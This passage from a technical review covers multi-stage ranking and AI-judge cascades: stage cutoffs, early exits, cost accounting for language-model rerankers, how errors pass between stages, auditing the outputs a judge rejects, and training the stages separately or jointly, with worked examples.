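| 2 | 400 | 0.4511 | 0.4476 | 18,297 |
| 3 | 2,500 and 700 | 0.4492 | 0.4501 | 110,472 |
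| 4 | 3,000, 2,000 and 700 | 0.4446 | 0.4435 | 106,465 |
| 5 | 2,000, 800, 500 and 80 | 0.4343 | 0.4408 | 80,612 |

They concluded that three stages gave the best trade-off across all the designs. In this table, though, the two-stage cascade was about as accurate as the three-stage one and used a sixth of the computation. That is roughly the amount needed to compute nearly all the features for 400 pages and very little for the other 4,600. With only 150 queries, chance could explain small differences in NDCG, but not the difference in computation. More stages don't necessarily reduce computation if the cutoffs between them let many pages through.

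### Stopping early on a page or a query

A fixed cutoff treats all the pages in a stage alike, but some are clearly poor matches after a fraction of the scoring. *Early exit optimizations for additive machine learned ranking systems* (Cambazoglu, Zaragoza and colleagues, 2010) introduced early exits for rankers made of many decision trees. These let the ranker drop a page partway through scoring it, as in a soft cascade.

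Scoring 1,000 pages with a 1,000-tree ranker takes a million tree evaluations. If 900 of the pages are so far behind after 100 trees that they are unlikely to reach the top ten, the ranker can drop them. It then needs only 190,000 evaluations (1,000 pages × 100 trees + 100 pages × 900 trees). For all 1,000 pages, it still has to compute every feature that the first 100 trees use.

*Learning Early Exit Strategies for Additive Ranking Ensembles* (2021) trains a small classifier to decide from the partial scores whether to stop scoring early. On one data set, this made scoring more than five times as fast, and NDCG@10 fell by less than 0.05%.

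A ranker can also stop scoring early for a whole query and return the order it has so far. *Query-level Early Exit for Additive Learning-to-Rank Ensembles* (Lucchese, 2020) reports that this made scoring up to 2.2 times as fast and raised NDCG@10 by up to 7.5%. Results can improve because later trees make the order worse for some queries, even though they help on average.

### A different cutoff for each query

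*Dynamic Cutoff Prediction in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (Culpepper, Clarke and Lin, 2016) sets the number of first-stage candidates, called the cutoff, separately for each query. A chain of classifiers considers the possible cutoffs from smallest to largest and stops at the first one it predicts will be enough. Training compares the final results at a small cutoff with those from a much larger pool of candidates, so it needs no human relevance grades. An earlier version, *Dynamic Trade-Off Prediction in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (2016), reports an average cutoff of 2,071, whereas a fixed cutoff had to be 3,535 to lose equally little quality.

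In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied how many passages a neural reranker should process. They retrieved passages for 1,000 queries with BM25, reranked them to various depths with a neural model, and used a language model to grade the passages for relevance. For each query, they found the smallest depth that gave the best top ten passages.

Results for some queries kept improving as the reranker processed more passages, while results for others stopped improving early or got worse. This is probably because each extra passage is another chance for the reranker to score a bad one too high. If the best number of passages were chosen for each query, the reranker would process a fifth as many as with a fixed 1,000 per query, and the results would be more than 7% better.

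The best depth, meaning the number of passages to rerank, isn't known in advance. Huo and colleagues tried eleven standard methods of predicting how well a search has gone, many of which use the spread of the first-stage scores. To match the quality of reranking 1,000 passages, or come within about 1% of it, ten of the methods needed an average depth of at least 736, and the best needed 511. Using a language model to grade BM25's top ten passages instead cut the average depth to 331.

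But these figures don't include the computation used for grading. Ten language-model judgments save about 669 runs of the reranker, so they reduce total computation only if each judgment uses less than about 67 runs would. Huo and colleagues also used the language model's grades to measure success, which may favor this predictor. They argue that the grades apply to different lists, one before reranking and one after, and that the other predictors were evaluated the same way.

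With a better first stage, the next stage needs to examine fewer results. When Huo and colleagues replaced BM25 with SPLADE, a learned retrieval model, the best average number to examine was around 20.

How many passages to rerank can also depend on how busy the system is. *Less can be More* (2026) describes a system in which a reranker chooses passages for a language model that writes an answer. When the reranker's queue will take longer to clear than the language model's, the reranker is the bottleneck, so the system reranks fewer passages. Otherwise it reranks as many as it is allowed to. *AMBER* (2026) shares one budget among many queries and uses it for the comparisons likely to be most informative, whichever query they belong to.

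### Time limits and minimum results in a shopping search

A cascade can use an acceptable amount of computation on average and still be too slow on some searches or return too few results on others. *Cascade Ranking for Operational E-commerce Search* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) addresses both problems at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site that handled about 40,000 searches a second. A search for a popular kind of product could match millions of items and take too long, while an unusual search could have only a few results left after the cascade filtered them. The paper's targets were for every search to take at most 130 milliseconds and return at least 200 products.

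Taobao's previous system had two stages. The first ranked products by sales volume alone and kept 6,000, and the second used the rest of more than 40 features. Liu and colleagues replaced it with three stages and trained them to minimize

prediction error + β × expected cost + δ × shortfall in results + ε × excess delay

The designer sets β, δ and ε. Each stage estimates the probability that a product should pass, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of survivors. Multiplying that number by the computation needed per product for the next stage's features gives the next stage's expected computation. The shortfall is roughly 50 if a search returns 150 products, and close to zero if it returns 300. The expected number of survivors also sets the cutoff for each search, so popular and unusual searches get different cutoffs.

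The next table compares the systems on logged searches. AUC is the probability that a product the shopper clicked or bought scores higher than one the shopper ignored.

| System | AUC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, all features | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| One stage, cheap features only | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Previous two-stage system | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| New cascade, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| New cascade, β = 10 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

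The new cascade performed better than the old one with the same amount of computation but, as on the Yahoo data, much worse than a model that computed everything. In live tests with β set to 5, it used about 20% less processor time than the old system.

Adding the limits on delay and results moved computation from popular searches to unusual ones. For "swimming", the number of results fell from 5,700 to 3,100 and the delay from 170 to 108 milliseconds. About 5% fewer shoppers left the page within a second. For "floor wax", the number of results rose about eightfold and clicks rose by 6.7%.

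Adjusting β also let Taobao prepare for Singles' Day, a sales event that triples its search traffic. In earlier years, engineers had switched off computationally heavy features or nearly halved the number of candidates. In 2016 they instead set β to 10, which cut processor use from 32% to 18% in a trial a few days before the event. On the day, processor use peaked at 75%, slightly above the 70% target, but they kept every feature and added some.

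### Counting the cost of a language-model reranker

Most of a language model's computation goes into reading and writing text, so the amount needed to compute separate features is no longer a good measure of efficiency. Bruch and colleagues also include energy, storage, and the time and examples needed for training. Recent papers on language-model rerankers mostly measure operations, tokens or delay.

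*Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures computation by counting arithmetic operations. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. It also performs operations to compare tokens with one another, and their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs at least 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 trillion operations to read 500 tokens.

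Unlike delay, this count doesn't depend on the hardware. It also reflects the size of the model, which the number of runs or tokens does not. The table shows some of Peng and colleagues' results for reranking BM25's top 100 passages, which had an NDCG@10 of 0.506 before reranking.

| Model and method | Runs per query | Operations per query (trillions) | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large, each passage separately | 100 | 9 | 0.654 |
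| Flan-T5 XL, each passage separately | 100 | 36 | 0.650 |
| Flan-T5 XL, selected pairs | 242 | 259 | 0.705 |
| Flan-T5 XL, all pairs | 9,900 | 6,826 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tournament of small groups | 130 | 2,274 | 0.757 |

Comparing all pairs took 26 times as many operations as comparing selected pairs, for a gain of 0.008. Peng and colleagues also score efficiency by dividing NDCG by the number of operations. That ratio is a poor guide to which reranker to use because it favors methods that do very little computation, and BM25 would score higher on it than every model in the table.

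Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, count tokens but weight them by type:

effective tokens = new input + α × cached input + β × output

Cached input has a weight, α, of between 0.1 and 0.5 in the calculations, because the model has already processed that text and can reuse it. Output has a weight, β, of between 3 and 7, because it is slower and more expensive to produce. To compare models of different sizes, the calculations also multiply the reranker's tokens by its relative number of operations.

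They used this measure to study an AI agent that answers difficult questions by searching repeatedly. With medium reasoning effort and 50 passages reranked per search, the agent answered 58% of questions correctly and took 60 seconds per question. With high effort and no reranking, it answered 51% correctly and took 185 seconds. Adding the reranker at high effort reduced the time to 151 seconds, partly because the agent needed fewer searches. Reducing the computation in one stage can therefore make the whole system slower.

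For a reranker that charges by the token, *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) calculates the cost of a query by multiplying the number of candidates by the tokens in each and the price per token. At the prices it lists, reranking 100 candidates of 500 tokens costs $2.50 per 1,000 queries. The benefit usually doesn't grow in proportion to the cost. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), reranking 100 candidates instead of 10 raised NDCG@10 from 33 to 40 on a scale of 100, for about ten times the cost.

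Users notice delay, and it can change which method looks more efficient. *ReasonRank* (2025) describes a reranker that reasons about several passages at once. It was 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a model of the same size that wrote out separate reasoning for each passage, although earlier comparisons of rerankers that don't reason had favored scoring passages one by one.

### Pricing the stages of a judge cascade

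The same cost formula works for a cascade of AI judges, with people as one of the stages. Suppose a small judge costs 1 unit per answer and grades every answer, a stronger judge costs 50 units and grades 20% of them, and a person costs 2,000 units and grades 1% of all answers. The average cost per answer is 1 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 31 units.

People account for 20 of those 31 units, so halving the share of answers that reach them would save 10 units, while making the small judge free would save only 1. Doubling the small judge's cost would add 1 unit, but would still be worthwhile if it cut the share of answers reaching the stronger judge from 20% to 17%, which would save 1.5 units.

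Judges can also reuse work. If an answer contains computer code, the designer can run its tests once and give the results to every judge. If the answer cites a document, one search can find the relevant passage for every judge.

A judge can cache a long text and reuse it for several questions. If it has to answer five questions of 100 tokens each about a 10,000-token transcript, five separate readings take 50,500 input tokens. If the transcript comes first in the prompt and cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the first question costs the same as 10,100 uncached tokens and each of the others the same as 1,100, for a total of 14,500. A different model further down the cascade cannot use this cache and has to read the transcript again, so it is cheapest to ask each judge all of its questions together.

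## How do errors pass from stage to stage, and how can they be measured?

The share of sought items that a cascade finds depends on how many each stage misses and how much those misses overlap. Three judges that each miss 5% of the violations in a set of model outputs may together miss anywhere from 5% to 15% of them. Most of these misses go unnoticed in daily operation, because nobody rechecks items that an early stage has dropped.

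### Rates on survivors and rates on all items

The product rules for the Viola–Jones detector always hold because they use each stage's rates on the items that earlier stages passed. An engineer can also test each stage alone on all the sought items, including those that earlier stages would drop, but multiplying those rates gives the cascade's overall detection rate only if the stages' errors are independent.

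Suppose there are 1,000 items to find and three stages, and each stage misses 50 of the 1,000 when tested alone. The table shows what happens when the stages run in sequence.

| Which items the stages miss | Stage 1 keeps | Stage 2 keeps, of those that reach it | Stage 3 keeps, of those that reach it | Whole cascade keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always different items | 95% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 85% |
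| Independent misses | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85.7% |
| Always the same items | 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The separate tests give 95% for every stage in all three rows, so they cannot show which row describes the cascade. They only establish that the cascade misses at least as many items as its worst stage does alone, and at most the total that all the stages miss when tested separately.

The drawback of rates on survivors is that they change when an earlier stage changes. In the last row, the second stage keeps every sought item that reaches it. If the designer removes the first stage because the second looks perfect, the second stage will miss the same 50 items that the first stage missed.

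### What shared errors do in each kind of cascade

A rejection cascade loses fewer faces when its stages tend to miss the same ones. If all three stages would reject the same half-shadowed face, the cascade loses one face, but if each stage rejects a different face, it loses three.

A cascade lets more unwanted items through when its stages share false positives. Suppose each of three stages passes 20% of all unwanted items. If their errors are independent, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the unwanted items get through. If all three pass the same items, 20% get through, which is 25 times as many. The second and third stages then use computation without rejecting any of the unwanted items that the first stage let through.

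Stages that are alike tend to share both kinds of error. Three copies of one judge would keep 95% of the violations and 20% of the clean outputs, the same as a single copy, so the extra copies filter out nothing more. Three judges with independent errors would keep 85.7% of the violations and 0.8% of the clean outputs. They remove so many clean outputs that the designer can loosen their thresholds to recover some of the lost violations.

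Viola and Jones trained each stage on the false positives of the stages before it, which helped by making the stages less likely to share false positives.

When both stages of a ranking cascade make the same errors, the loss of good passages at the first stage can go unnoticed. Suppose BM25 and the reranker both favor passages that repeat the query's words. BM25 drops a good passage that uses other words, but the reranker would have ranked it low anyway. Sending more passages to the reranker doesn't change the final results, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that BM25 drops nothing of value.

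Shared errors do the most damage in a deferral cascade, because they can make the fallback useless. Suppose a first judge grades 1,000 answers. It is confident about 800 and wrong on 40 of those. It forwards the other 200, 60 of which it would have graded wrongly. Used alone, it would be right 90% of the time.

Suppose one possible fallback, Judge A, is wrong on 10% of answers, independently of the first judge. It makes 20 mistakes on the 200 answers it receives. With the 40 confident mistakes, the cascade makes 60 errors and is right 94% of the time. Another possible fallback, Judge B, is more accurate overall and is wrong on only 60 of the 1,000 answers, but those are the same 60 forwarded answers that the first judge would have got wrong. The cascade still makes 100 errors, as many as the first judge would make alone. Judge B could have corrected the 40 confident mistakes, but it never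 receives those answers.

A fallback judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. The designer needs to know how accurate it is on the forwarded items. This matters in practice because Rao and Callison-Burch found that two different kinds of AI judge share many of their errors.

### The ceiling set by the first stage

A ranking cascade cannot return more of the relevant documents than its first stage finds. Dang, Bendersky and Croft, in *Two-Stage Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, measured how much this limit matters. At the time, most researchers were improving the second stage and leaving BM25 as the first.

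One example is the query "lower heart rate", for which BM25 found 30 relevant pages. Multiple source expansion (MSE), which adds related terms from sources such as Wikipedia, added "hr", "beta", "block", "exercise" and "bpm" and found 73. After the second stage reordered each list, NDCG@20 was 0.199 with BM25 as the first stage and 0.589 with MSE.

That query is an extreme case. For short keyword queries, replacing BM25 with MSE raised the first stage's average recall from 59% to 76% on the Gov2 collection and from 67% to 75% on part of ClueWeb09. The first stage passed on 1,000 pages per query in both cases.

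A better first stage can help by giving the second stage more relevant pages to reorder and better training examples. Dang and colleagues separated these two effects by training the second stage on pages that MSE retrieved, then using it to reorder pages that BM25 retrieved.

The table gives NDCG@20 and mean average precision. To calculate average precision for a query, we go down the list and, at each relevant page, take the share of pages so far that are relevant. We average these shares over all the relevant pages, counting zero for any missing from the list. Average precision therefore falls whenever the first stage misses a relevant page, while NDCG@20 depends much more on the top of the list.

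| First stage in training | First stage in use | Gov2: NDCG@20 | Gov2: average precision | ClueWeb09: NDCG@20 | ClueWeb09: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | BM25 | 0.478 | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| MSE | BM25 | 0.503 | 0.315 | 0.307 | 0.253 |
| MSE | MSE | 0.502 | 0.361 | 0.322 | 0.272 |

On Gov2, better training accounts for the whole gain in NDCG@20, but finding more relevant pages accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in average precision. When there are plenty of good pages, a searcher who looks only at the top of the list may not notice that the first stage missed many others, but a searcher who needs every relevant page will. The second stage also uses the first stage's score as a feature, so some of the gain attributed to better training may come from a more useful score.

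The ceiling remains with much newer models. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with their recent projects. They tested whether search systems could find those papers among 191,000 others, given only each project's starting question. The top 100 results of a strong retrieval model contained 70% of the papers the researchers named. AI agents that searched repeatedly with the same model found almost none of the rest.

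Kim and colleagues also tested how much the missing papers limited the next stage. They gave language models the first 20 results to rerank, then repeated the test after replacing some of the wrong papers in each list with credited papers that the first stage had missed. Stronger rerankers gained more from this swap, so a weak first stage does more harm as later stages improve.

But some losses happened after the first stage. One agent left 43% of the credited papers in the retriever's top 100 out of its own top 20, and another left out 52%. One of these agents retrieved two credited papers with its first search but included neither in its final list.

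Raising the limit that the first stage sets on later stages can be cheap. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents*, using a small language model to expand each query before the search raised BM25's NDCG@10 from 0.145 to 0.289. A model that cost 27 times as much raised it only to 0.300.

Expansion doesn't always help, though. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an older model, expand their research questions, recall rose slightly for broad questions and fell slightly for narrow ones. When the model instead wrote imaginary abstracts of useful papers to search with, recall fell by about half. Their retriever ranks papers by similarity to the question, and the papers that researchers had considered and rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they credited.

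### When a longer list makes the last stage worse

Passing more items to the next stage can raise the ceiling, but only if that stage can handle the extra items, nearly all of which are irrelevant.

Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, found that the rerankers of the time often could not. They tested four popular rerankers on the results of three first-stage methods, using five public data sets and three from companies. Each collection had about 10,000 documents or fewer, and the longest lists the rerankers processed had 5,000 or more. They measured the share of relevant documents that ended up in the top ten.

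| Result | Public data, 60 combinations | Company data, 27 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking helped at some list length | 85% | 89% |
| It helped, and the longest list gave the best result | 3% | 15% |
| It helped at some length, but the longest list gave a worse result than no reranking | 53% | 44% |

In one example, the query was about how a molecule binds to two human ion channels. The first stage ranked a relevant paper first, but the reranker moved it down to 35th. The reranker also moved a paper about an exercise program for older people from 3,646th place to third. Jacob and colleagues call such results "phantom hits" because they have no apparent connection to the query. They also checked the results by hand and ruled out the possibility that the rerankers were finding good documents that nobody had labeled.

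Rare mistakes can do a lot of damage when the base rate is low. Suppose a reranker scores one irrelevant document in 1,000 above the right one. In a list of 100, an average of 0.1 irrelevant documents rank above the right one, so it usually comes first. In a list of 10,000, about ten rank above it, so it often drops out of the top ten, even though the reranker's error rate per document is the same.

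Jacob and colleagues suspect that training made the problem worse. Developers trained one retrieval model with 16,384 random irrelevant documents at a time but used only four for the matching reranker, because each comparison took the reranker much more computation. Rerankers also tend to be trained on documents that a first stage has already selected, so a document ranked 3,646th is unlike anything in their training. Similarly, the late stages of a face detector are never trained on blank walls. A first stage therefore reduces the next stage's computation and also filters out items unlike those the next stage was trained on.

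In the same study, one kind of reranker kept improving as the list grew from 50 to 1,000 documents. This was GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose language model, which ordered 20 documents at a time. Jacob and colleagues tested it with only one first-stage method and considered it too slow for practical use.

More recent tests have mostly found milder effects, on much shorter lists. The clearest decline was in MiniLM, an old, small reranker. *BRIGHT+* (2025) found that it gave worse results with 100 candidates than with 10, and worse than no reranking at all. Huo and colleagues, who also used an older kind of reranker, found that longer lists generally improved results for the query "who sings the song 8675 jenny" but not for "where is the clackamas county fair held?", where they could even make results worse.

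Newer rerankers often give steadily better results as they receive more candidates. In *SkillRet* (2026), which tests searches for instruction files that AI agents can use, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B raised NDCG@10 from 0.530 to 0.585 with 10 candidates, 0.619 with 20 and 0.654 with 50. Results from the Gemini reranker in *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* were also still improving at 100 candidates.

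But the same Qwen reranker hardly improved the results of a search of visual documents. *RidgeRank* (2026) reports that its NDCG@5 stayed between 0.603 and 0.626 at every list length from 5 to 100 candidates, while the first stage alone scored 0.609. One version of the paper's own reranker rose from 0.652 with 5 candidates to 0.711 with 20, then fell to 0.705 with 100, while another version kept rising slowly. The benefit of a longer list therefore depends on how well the reranker suits the task, and a result from one collection may not hold on another.

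A longer list may not be worth the extra computation, even where it does no harm. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 to 100 candidates roughly doubled the computation and brought in only 8 more matches that people had labeled as relevant. The change in the final results was small enough to be due to chance.

A reranker that processes the whole list in one prompt has a further problem, because each document makes the prompt longer. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that results improved up to about 30 documents on one task and 40 on another, then leveled off or declined.

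The longest list that any newer reranker received was 160 candidates, in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so none of these tests shows that newer rerankers would work well on 5,000. An engineer who wants to pass more candidates to the next stage should first measure the final results at several cutoffs.

### Labeled sets that include the rejects

The most direct way to measure hidden losses is to label a validation set and run every stage on all of it, including items that an earlier stage would drop. This gives each stage's error rates on the items that would normally reach it and on the full set, and it shows which errors the stages share.

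The measured miss rate is more precise when the labeled set contains more of the items being sought. If a stage misses 20 of 1,000 labeled violations, its true miss rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. If it misses 2 of 100, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. If 1% of outputs are violations, people would have to label about 100,000 random outputs to find 1,000 violations.

To reduce labeling, search researchers usually label only the pages that at least one of several systems ranked near the top, a method called pooling. Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat point out in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* that if none of the systems ranked a page highly, it goes unlabeled, and most evaluations then count it as irrelevant. Those evaluations don't penalize a first stage for dropping the page, even if it is relevant.

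Other shortcuts have similar gaps. Kim and colleagues could have used each project's reference list as its set of helpful papers. For questions about one part of a project, they would have missed 44% of the papers that the researchers credited, because the researchers never cited those papers in their own work.

### Comparing a filtered run with the full system

Clarke and colleagues developed a way to evaluate a first stage without relevance labels. They run the final ranker twice, once on all the documents and once on only those the first stage kept. They then calculate the largest loss that the difference between the two rankings could represent.

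The calculation needs a way to score a ranking. Clarke and colleagues mostly use rank-biased precision, which imagines a reader who looks at the first result and then goes on to each further result with probability p. The result at rank i has a weight of

(1 − p) × pⁱ⁻¹

and the score of a ranking is the sum of the weights of its relevant results. If p is 0.8, the first three weights are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128.

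Suppose the first stage drops the documents that the full system would have ranked 4th, 7th and 11th. The loss is greatest if those three documents are relevant and all the others are not. The full ranking then scores

0.2 × (0.8³ + 0.8⁶ + 0.8¹⁰) = 0.176

and the filtered ranking scores zero. Whatever the true labels are, the first stage cannot have lowered the score by more than 0.176. If some of the remaining documents were relevant too, the loss would be no larger, because removing documents from a list can only move the others up.

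Clarke and colleagues checked this bound against human labels. They tried 31 first stages with nine cutoffs each, from 20 to 10,000 documents, on 50 queries. Combinations with a smaller bound nearly always had higher average precision. The rank correlation between the bound and average precision was −0.93, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. When the bound was below 0.15 (with p set to 0.95), the first stage had little effect on average precision.

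Because they needed no labels, they could test 40,000 queries. With BM25 as the first stage and a cutoff of 1,000, the typical bound was about 0.2. Another first stage did badly at every cutoff. It found the pages containing every query word and kept those with the highest PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a page.

Testing so many queries also reveals individual failures that an average would hide. For "buying first home", the bound was 1, the worst possible value, even when BM25 passed 10,000 pages to the next stage, none of which was among the full system's top 1,000. A huge number of pages contain these common words in similar proportions, and BM25's scores for its top 10,000 ranged only from 3.75 to 3.87, so its choice among them was nearly arbitrary. For "basscat boats", even the PageRank method lost almost nothing at a cutoff of 100, because only 102 pages contained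 both words.

As Clarke and colleagues state, the method treats the full system's ranking as correct, so it cannot detect that system's errors. If the full system ranks an excellent page 5,000th, a first stage can drop that page with almost no measured loss.

An early stage can also improve the final results. In a test with a different final ranker, the best first stages raised average precision well above the full system's 0.12, apparently by removing some bad pages before they reached the final ranker. The bound never fell below about 0.2 in that test, so it counted these helpful changes as possible losses, and only human labels could show that the results had improved.

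A developer can compare AI judges in the same way by running the strong judge on a random sample of the outputs that the cheap judge dismissed. The share that the strong judge flags is an estimate of the loss relative to that judge. If both judges overlook the same kind of violation, the estimate will be zero for that kind, however common it is.

### A screen of 100,000 outputs

A hypothetical rejection cascade for finding rule violations shows how hard it is to check a first stage. A developer has 100,000 model outputs, of which 1,000 break a rule. The first judge sends 98% of the violations and 20% of the clean outputs to a second judge. Of the outputs it receives, the second judge sends 95% of the violations and 10% of the clean ones to human reviewers.

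| Point in the cascade | Violations | Clean outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the first judge | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| First judge rejects | 20 | 79,200 | 79,220 |
| Reach the second judge | 980 | 19,800 | 20,780 |
| Second judge rejects | 49 | 17,820 | 17,869 |
| Reach people | 931 | 1,980 | 2,911 |

The cascade loses 69 violations, 20 at the first stage and 49 at the second. It keeps 93.1% of all violations, which is 0.98 × 0.95.

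People read fewer than 3% of the outputs, and about a third of those they read are real violations. But they would see the same 931 violations if there had been 1,700 to begin with and the first judge had missed 720, so the last row of the table can't be used to tell these cases apart.

### Auditing the first judge's rejects

Suppose people check a random 300 of the first judge's 79,220 rejects and find no violations. This is weak evidence, because only about one reject in 4,000 is a violation, so an audit of 300 has a 93% chance of finding none.

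If a share p of the rejects are violations, the chance that an audit finds none in n random checks is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a reasonable upper limit on the share of violations after an audit that finds none. For 300 checks, the limit is 1%, or about 790 of the 79,220 rejects. If the first judge had missed 790 violations while passing on 980, its detection rate would be 55% instead of 98%.

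The limit falls slowly as the audit grows. Checking 2,400 rejects and finding no violations would lower it to about 100. To lower it to 20, people would have to find no violations in about 12,000 rejects. That is four times as many outputs as the cascade was meant to send them. If the rejects contained 20 violations, an audit of that size would find three on average.

Random checks find more violations at the second stage, where one reject in 365 is a violation. Checking 300 random rejects there would find 0.8 violations on average, compared with 0.08 at the first stage.

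Auditors can also target the rejects most likely to be violations, such as those scoring just below the first judge's threshold. Suppose 10 of the 20 missed violations are among the 4,000 highest-scoring rejects. Checking 1,000 of those 4,000 would find two or three violations, while checking 1,000 random rejects would usually find none.

A targeted audit provides no evidence about violations that the first judge dismissed confidently, so auditors need to sample the low-scoring rejects as well. Suppose they check 1,000 of the 4,000 high-scoring rejects and find two violations, then check 1,000 of the other 75,220 rejects and find none. They can estimate that the first group contains about eight violations, but the second could still contain as many as 226.

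The developer could use the second judge to audit all 79,220 rejects, but this would produce false alarms. If the second judge sent 10% of the clean outputs to people, as it does with the clean outputs it normally sees, they would have to read 7,920 clean outputs to find at most 20 violations. The number of false alarms might be much lower, because the first judge's rejects are probably easier to recognize as clean. The developer would have to measure the second judge's rates again on these rejects.

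Testing the first judge on outputs that people already know to be violations is much more efficient. If the judge sends all 300 known violations to the next stage, the same 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate, or about 10 of the 1,000 violations. A judge with a true miss rate of 2% would miss about six of the 300, so the test would probably reveal the problem.

This calculation assumes that the known violations are a fair sample of all violations. Known violations are often ones that an earlier judge or reviewer caught, so they are easier to detect than average, and the set will contain no examples of a new kind of violation. Auditors can find a new kind by randomly checking the rejects, if they recognize it, but with one violation in 4,000 rejects, they will need many checks.

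## Should the stages be trained separately or together?

Engineers usually train the stages of a cascade one at a time, which is simple and lets them replace one stage without touching the others. But each stage determines what the next one receives, so a stage that does well on its own test can still make the final results worse. Joint training adjusts all the stages to reduce the error of the whole cascade. It has clearly helped some systems and made no difference to others. Engineers can get much of the same benefit from separate training if they choose the training data and objectives well.

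### A better stage can make a worse cascade

*PAIR* (2026) shows the appeal of separate stages. LinkedIn's engineers replaced the first stage of a system that recommends people's profiles and left the later ranker unchanged. The click-through rate rose by 7.5%. They could attribute the whole gain to the new stage because nothing else had changed, and they could easily have undone the change.

When a stage is trained separately, its test may ignore what later stages will do with its output. Suppose a final ranker always puts clickbait first and shows ten results. First stage A keeps 90 of 100 good pages and ten clickbait pages, while first stage B keeps 70 of the good pages and no clickbait. A has better recall, but the ranker shows ten clickbait pages if it gets A's output and ten good pages if it gets B's.

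In *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which several fast models each nominate a few items and a slower ranker chooses among them. They proved that training the nominating models independently can lead to recommendations no better than random ones. This is a worst case, and joint training is not the only remedy, since carefully choosing which pool of items each model searches also reduced the problem.

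Retraining the later stages may not be enough either. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can worsen the models that depend on it, even after engineers retrain them. They found such cases in a realistic system that uses stereo cameras to detect cars and pedestrians.

### Training a reranker on the first stage's mistakes

A reranker needs to tell good pages from the bad ones that the first stage lets through. If its training examples come from elsewhere, it may never learn to do this. Viola and Jones avoided this problem in face detection by training each stage on the false positives of the stages before it.

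Gao, Dai and Callan (2021), in *Rethink Training of BERT Rerankers in Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline*, measured what happens when a reranker's training examples don't match the documents the first stage passes to it. They searched 3 million web documents with several first stages and had BERT rerank the top 100. The first stages included BM25 and a stronger one, HDCT, which uses BERT in advance to estimate how important each word is to its document.

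The table gives the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant document, multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100. "Source of wrong examples" is the first stage whose irrelevant results the reranker trained on.

| First stage in use | Source of wrong examples | Standard training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | BM25 | 36.97 | 39.66 |
| BM25 | HDCT | 35.80 | 38.10 |
| HDCT | BM25 | 28.98 | 40.78 |
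| HDCT | HDCT | 40.84 | 43.38 |

Replacing BM25 with HDCT improves the first stage, but if the old reranker is kept, with standard training, the score falls from 36.97 to 28.98. Retraining the reranker on HDCT's mistakes raises the score to 40.84.

Gao and colleagues explain that the irrelevant results from a better first stage have more in common with the relevant ones, so a reranker that learned to rely on those common features can no longer separate the two. The opposite mismatch did much less harm. A reranker trained on HDCT's mistakes lost only about one point when it reranked BM25's results.

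The last column shows a second remedy. Standard training considers one document at a time and asks whether it is relevant. Contrastive training compares a relevant document with several irrelevant ones from the same search. If the reranker gives document d a score of s(d), the penalty is

penalty = −ln(e^s(relevant) / sum of e^s(d) over the whole group)

Suppose the relevant document scores 3 and three irrelevant ones score 2, 0 and 0. The fraction is about 0.68 and the penalty 0.38. Adding 2 points to all four scores would leave the penalty unchanged. Giving points for a feature that all the documents share, such as having the query's words in the title, therefore doesn't lower the reranker's penalty.

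With contrastive training, a reranker that had trained on BM25's mistakes still scored 40.78 on HDCT's results. Training on HDCT's own mistakes added another 2.6 points. Neither contrastive training nor training on the first stage's mistakes requires training the stages together. The engineer only has to run the first stage before training the second, and retrain the second when the first changes.

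### Replacing the hard cutoff with a smooth gate

Collecting the right examples adapts later stages to earlier ones, but it doesn't train an early stage to improve the final results. Neural networks are normally trained by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each part of a network would affect the final error. A cutoff interferes with this because slightly raising a page's first-stage score doesn't change which pages survive unless the page crosses the cutoff, and then the change is sudden.

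Gallagher, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Optimization of Cascade Ranking Models*, replaced the cutoff with a smooth gate when calculating these effects. If h is a page's score and κ is the score of the last page that survives, the gate is

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − κ)/σ))

The constant σ sets how gradual the gate is. With κ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the gate is 0.88 for a page that scores 3, 0.40 for a page that scores 1.8, and 0.05 for a page that scores 0.5. Training treats the page that scores 1.8 as 40% passed to the next stage.

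In a two-stage cascade that uses the last score each page receives, the smoothed final score is

(1 − g) × first-stage score + g × second-stage score

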